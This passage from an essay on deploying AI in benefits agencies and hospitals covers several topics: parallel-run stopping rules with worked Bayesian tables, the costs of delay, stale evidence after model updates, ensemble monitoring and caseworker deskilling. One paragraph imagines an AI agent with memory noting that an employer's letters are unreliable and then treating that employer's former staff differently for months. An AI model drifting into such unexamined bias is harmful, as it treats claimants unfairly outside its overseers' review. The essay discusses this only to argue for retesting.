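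HealthDay's summary, that only three devices "have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness", overstates the result. Some devices only measure something or sort scans by urgency, so a trial of death rates wouldn't be a suitable test. Hospitals also run silent trials that they never register or publish. Although the finding doesn't show that the other 1,354 devices don't work, it means a hospital buying one will seldom find published evidence that patients do better with it, and so has to decide largely on evidence of its own.

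The researchers partly blame the approval route, which often relies on comparing a new device with one already on the market. If nobody showed that the older device helped patients, similarity to it doesn't show that the new one does.

Checks after adoption are often weak too. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI systems in use in radiology lack robust monitoring. Hospitals mostly rely on occasional reviews of a few hand-labelled cases.

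### A rule for stopping

When no regulator sets the date, an institution can compare the cost of another month of parallel running with the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose a smaller benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a week and automation would save $20 on each. A month's delay forgoes about $0.87 million in savings, and doing the work twice costs another $0.13 million, for a total of $1.0 million a month.

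The agency has already checked enough claims to be satisfied with the ordinary error rate. It still worries about a hidden fault that would cause $50 million of harm after the switch, for example through 2,500 wrongful refusals at $20,000 each. The agency estimates a 10% chance that such a fault exists. If it does, a month of parallel running has a 30% chance of finding it.

Let π be the chance that the fault exists, f the chance that a month finds it if it does, L the loss avoided by finding it, and c the monthly cost. Another month is worth running if

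π × f × L > c

A month that finds nothing makes the fault less likely. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

π′ = π(1 − f) / (1 − πf)

| Month | Chance that the fault exists, before the month | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.50 million | $1.0 million |
| 2 | 7.2% | $1.08 million | $1.0 million |
| 3 | 5.2% | $0.77 million | $1.0 million |

The agency should therefore switch after two months without a discovery. There would still be a 5.2% chance of a $50 million fault, an expected loss of about $2.6 million, but a third month of parallel running would cost $1.0 million and reduce that expected loss by only $0.77 million. Under this rule, an agency should switch even while a serious risk remains if another month of parallel running would cost more than the expected loss it removes.

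If the run finds a fault, the agency should repair it, raise its estimate of π, and restart the count. A fault that large got past all the earlier tests, so others may have too.

### How far the answer depends on guesses

The agency had to guess most of these inputs. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fault exists (10%) | No parallel run | 4 months |
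| Harm if it goes unnoticed ($50 million) | No parallel run | 4 months |
| Chance that a month finds it (30%) | No parallel run | 2 months |
| Monthly cost ($1.0 million) | 4 months | No parallel run |

Nobody at the agency could say with any confidence whether the chance of a hidden fault is 5%, 10% or 20%, yet a 5% chance leads to no parallel run, a 10% chance to two months and a 20% chance to four. Records of how often the agency's earlier software replacements had serious hidden faults would be a better basis than intuition, but most agencies have made few such replacements. Managers who want to switch early can also justify doing so with a low estimate. The agency should therefore settle its estimates before the run begins, and somebody outside the project should approve them.

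The calculation is more robust than it looks in the table, because nearby choices cost almost the same. After allowing for the chance that the run has already found the fault, the second month is worth only about $80,000 more than it costs on the original figures. An unnecessary third month would waste about $200,000. It is much more important to work out whether the harm could be $500 million instead of $50 million than to argue over a few weeks.

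Improving the search for faults is often worth more than extending it. On the original figures, the best plan gains the agency about $0.6 million compared with switching immediately. If extra reviewers doubled the monthly chance of finding the fault to 60%, the gain would be about $2.3 million before paying them, so hiring them would be worthwhile if they cost less than $1.7 million. A run in which nobody examines the results has almost no chance of finding a wrong decision, so it isn't worth even a month.

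Looking one month ahead also fails when a later month is more informative than an earlier one. Suppose the agency starts in October, and the fault affects only seasonal workers, who file in January. The parallel run can't find the fault before then, so an agency deciding month by month would switch at once. But if running in January would reveal the fault 90% of the time, running for all four months costs $4.0 million and gains $4.5 million. The banks' four-quarter minimum protects against this mistake. Replaying last January's claims would be cheaper, but it works only if the rules and forms haven't changed since.

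Being able to return to the old process justifies a shorter parallel run because it reduces L. If rollback would stop the harm halfway, at $25 million, the parallel run no longer pays for itself. But this is true only if the old process is still ready to take over, which becomes less likely with time.

### The case against waiting

The monthly cost calculated so far leaves out the old process's mistakes. In the earlier comparison of 100,000 claims at the larger agency, the AI system made 550 fewer errors than the old process over five weeks. If that advantage is real, each month of delay leads to about 480 extra wrong decisions. Delaying out of caution harms the people who receive those decisions, and no inquiry is likely to investigate their cases.

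Kalra and Groves (2017) make this argument for self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across hundreds of possible futures that varied in how fast the cars improved and how quickly people adopted them. In every future, early introduction saved more lives in the long run, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more.

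A regulator who waits for self-driving cars to be nearly perfect gives up two benefits. First, even slightly safer cars prevent some deaths each year. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, and were 10% safer than human drivers, about 400 fewer people would die each year. Second, having cars on the road gives developers experience that can make later versions safer, so an early start may mean the cars become 90% safer sooner.

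One difficulty with the policy is that somebody has to know that the cars are 10% safer. Using the same statistics as for test miles earlier, a developer would need about 55 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this for deaths with 95% confidence. For reported injuries, about 770 million miles would be enough. In practice, the choice is often between deploying a car that is probably safer and waiting longer to find out whether it is.

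A parallel run also differs from the delay that Kalra and Groves criticise, which keeps a system off the road when people already know that it is better than the alternative. The agency runs its systems side by side because it doesn't yet know whether its AI system is better than the caseworkers on average or contains the $50 million fault. Once the agency has good evidence that the system makes fewer harmful errors, Kalra and Groves's argument applies almost fully, and insisting on perfection would hurt claimants.

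The learning argument is weaker for the agency than for cars. A self-driving car has to drive to gain experience of the road, but the agency's system processes every live claim during a shadow run, so developers can find and repair many of its faults before it decides any claims. They can then use a small first stage of deployment to learn what only real decisions reveal.

Ending the parallel run too early can also cause delay. If a rushed system refuses thousands of people, politicians may ban a later version that would have helped them. The likelihood of a ban depends on public reaction, which is hard to model. Managers may also exaggerate the cost of waiting because it comes out of their own budget, while most of the harm from a bad switch falls on claimants.

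### Whether safety slows adoption anyway

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the need for safety already limits how fast AI spreads. They distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be fast, from the adoption of AI in people's work, which is slow. Where mistakes are dangerous, they say, adoption lags far behind what the technology can do in a laboratory, because institutions have to learn how each system fails in use.

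One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in a hospital it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor suspected an infection, which doesn't help that doctor. Running the tool silently beside normal care, and scoring only the warnings that came before treatment, would probably have exposed this problem.

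Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They point out that many doctors, lawyers and officials began using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. They also expect AI to speed up AI research inside companies where the safety rules of hospitals and banks don't apply, so slow adoption in hospitals would do little to slow the technology.

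The medical evidence supports part of each view. Fang and colleagues describe adoption of radiology AI as slow, although radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised. The slow adoption fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But the FDA authorised nearly all of those devices without published evidence that patients did better, so a requirement for strict proof of benefit can't explain the delay. Fang and colleagues suggest that verification is an obstacle, because clinicians often have to check each AI result themselves, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

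Informal use is the greater worry for a benefits agency. If caseworkers paste claimants' letters into a chatbot, the agency has in effect started using AI without a shadow run, without a record of which decisions the AI influenced, and without anyone having decided to switch. A formal parallel run that drags on for years may encourage informal use. Such use would also spoil the comparison, because the "old" process would no longer be free of AI.

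### Evidence that expires

A parallel run tests one version of a system, so its results no longer count as evidence once the model, its reference documents or its tools change. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Each component works roughly as designed, but the result is wrong. The same could happen in a benefits agency if someone added a new manual to the system's library without removing the old one.

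AI agents that keep notes between tasks can change without any update from the supplier. An agent might record that letters from a certain employer are unreliable, then treat that employer's former staff differently for months. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each change a system makes to itself as a new version that engineers have to test.

At 500 checked claims a week, the large agency needs five weeks to test one version of its system. If the supplier replaces the model every 13 weeks, the agency will spend nearly 40% of its time retesting. If the supplier replaces it every month, each new version will arrive before the agency has finished testing the last one. The agency can ask the supplier to keep a version unchanged for a year, but it will then miss improvements, including security fixes.

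A less laborious approach is to keep the claims that reviewers have already checked. The agency runs the new version of the AI system on them overnight and compares its decisions with the saved answers. It then runs the old and new versions on current claims for a short time and has reviewers examine the disagreements. Two versions of one model probably share more errors than a model and a caseworker do, so this comparison will reveal less than the first parallel run with caseworkers did. The saved answers also go out of date when the law changes, and they become a poor test if developers use them to tune the system.

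An agency can't run both versions in parallel if the supplier has already switched the old one off. Under the 2011 banking guidance, banks should have contingency plans for losing a supplier's model. An agency could go further and require in the contract that both versions stay available long enough to compare them.

Between formal tests, a group of other models can continuously check the main model's answers. Fang and colleagues built such a group for software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Five separately trained models examine the same scan, and the radiologist uses the share that agree with the main model to judge how far to trust its answer. The method doesn't require access to a commercial product's internals. In tests on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings of low confidence improved accuracy when the main model reported a bleed, however common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed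 and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the benefit.

A benefits agency would face the second situation on most claims, since serious errors are rare. The group also tended to fail on scans that human radiologists find hard, so it helps least where a second opinion would be most valuable. The group may be more useful for noticing change. If agreement fell from 97% to 94% of claims in the week after an update, the agency would have a reason to investigate before anyone had established the right answer to any claim.

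### Staff who lose practice

The old process also gets worse after the switch. Even if an agency keeps its old software running and its caseworkers on the payroll, the caseworkers will become less skilled at deciding claims once they stop doing it.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect among doctors at four clinics in Poland. The clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI after its introduction with those from the three months before. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards.

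The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the comparison was not randomised, so patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. The clinics were also doing many more colonoscopies by then, so tiredness could have contributed. The study is a reason to measure skill loss elsewhere, but it is not enough to predict the size of the loss in an office that handles benefit claims. Skills could fade faster among caseworkers on standby, who might decide no claims at all, whereas the doctors in the study were still performing colonoscopies every week.

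A rollback plan written on the day of the switch may overstate how well the old process would perform a year later. If caseworkers' error rate has risen from 3% of claims to 6% by then, returning to them might do more harm than leaving a mildly faulty AI system in place while engineers repair it.

The large agency could keep some of its caseworkers in practice by sending them a random 5% of claims, or 1,000 a week, to decide without AI. Because AI saves $20 per claim, this would cost about $1 million a year. It would also give the agency a permanent control group for spotting drift in the AI system's refusals. If each caseworker decides 50 claims a week, 20 people would stay in practice. The agency would need 400 to take back all 20,000 weekly claims, so in an emergency those 20 could handle only the most urgent cases and retrain colleagues.
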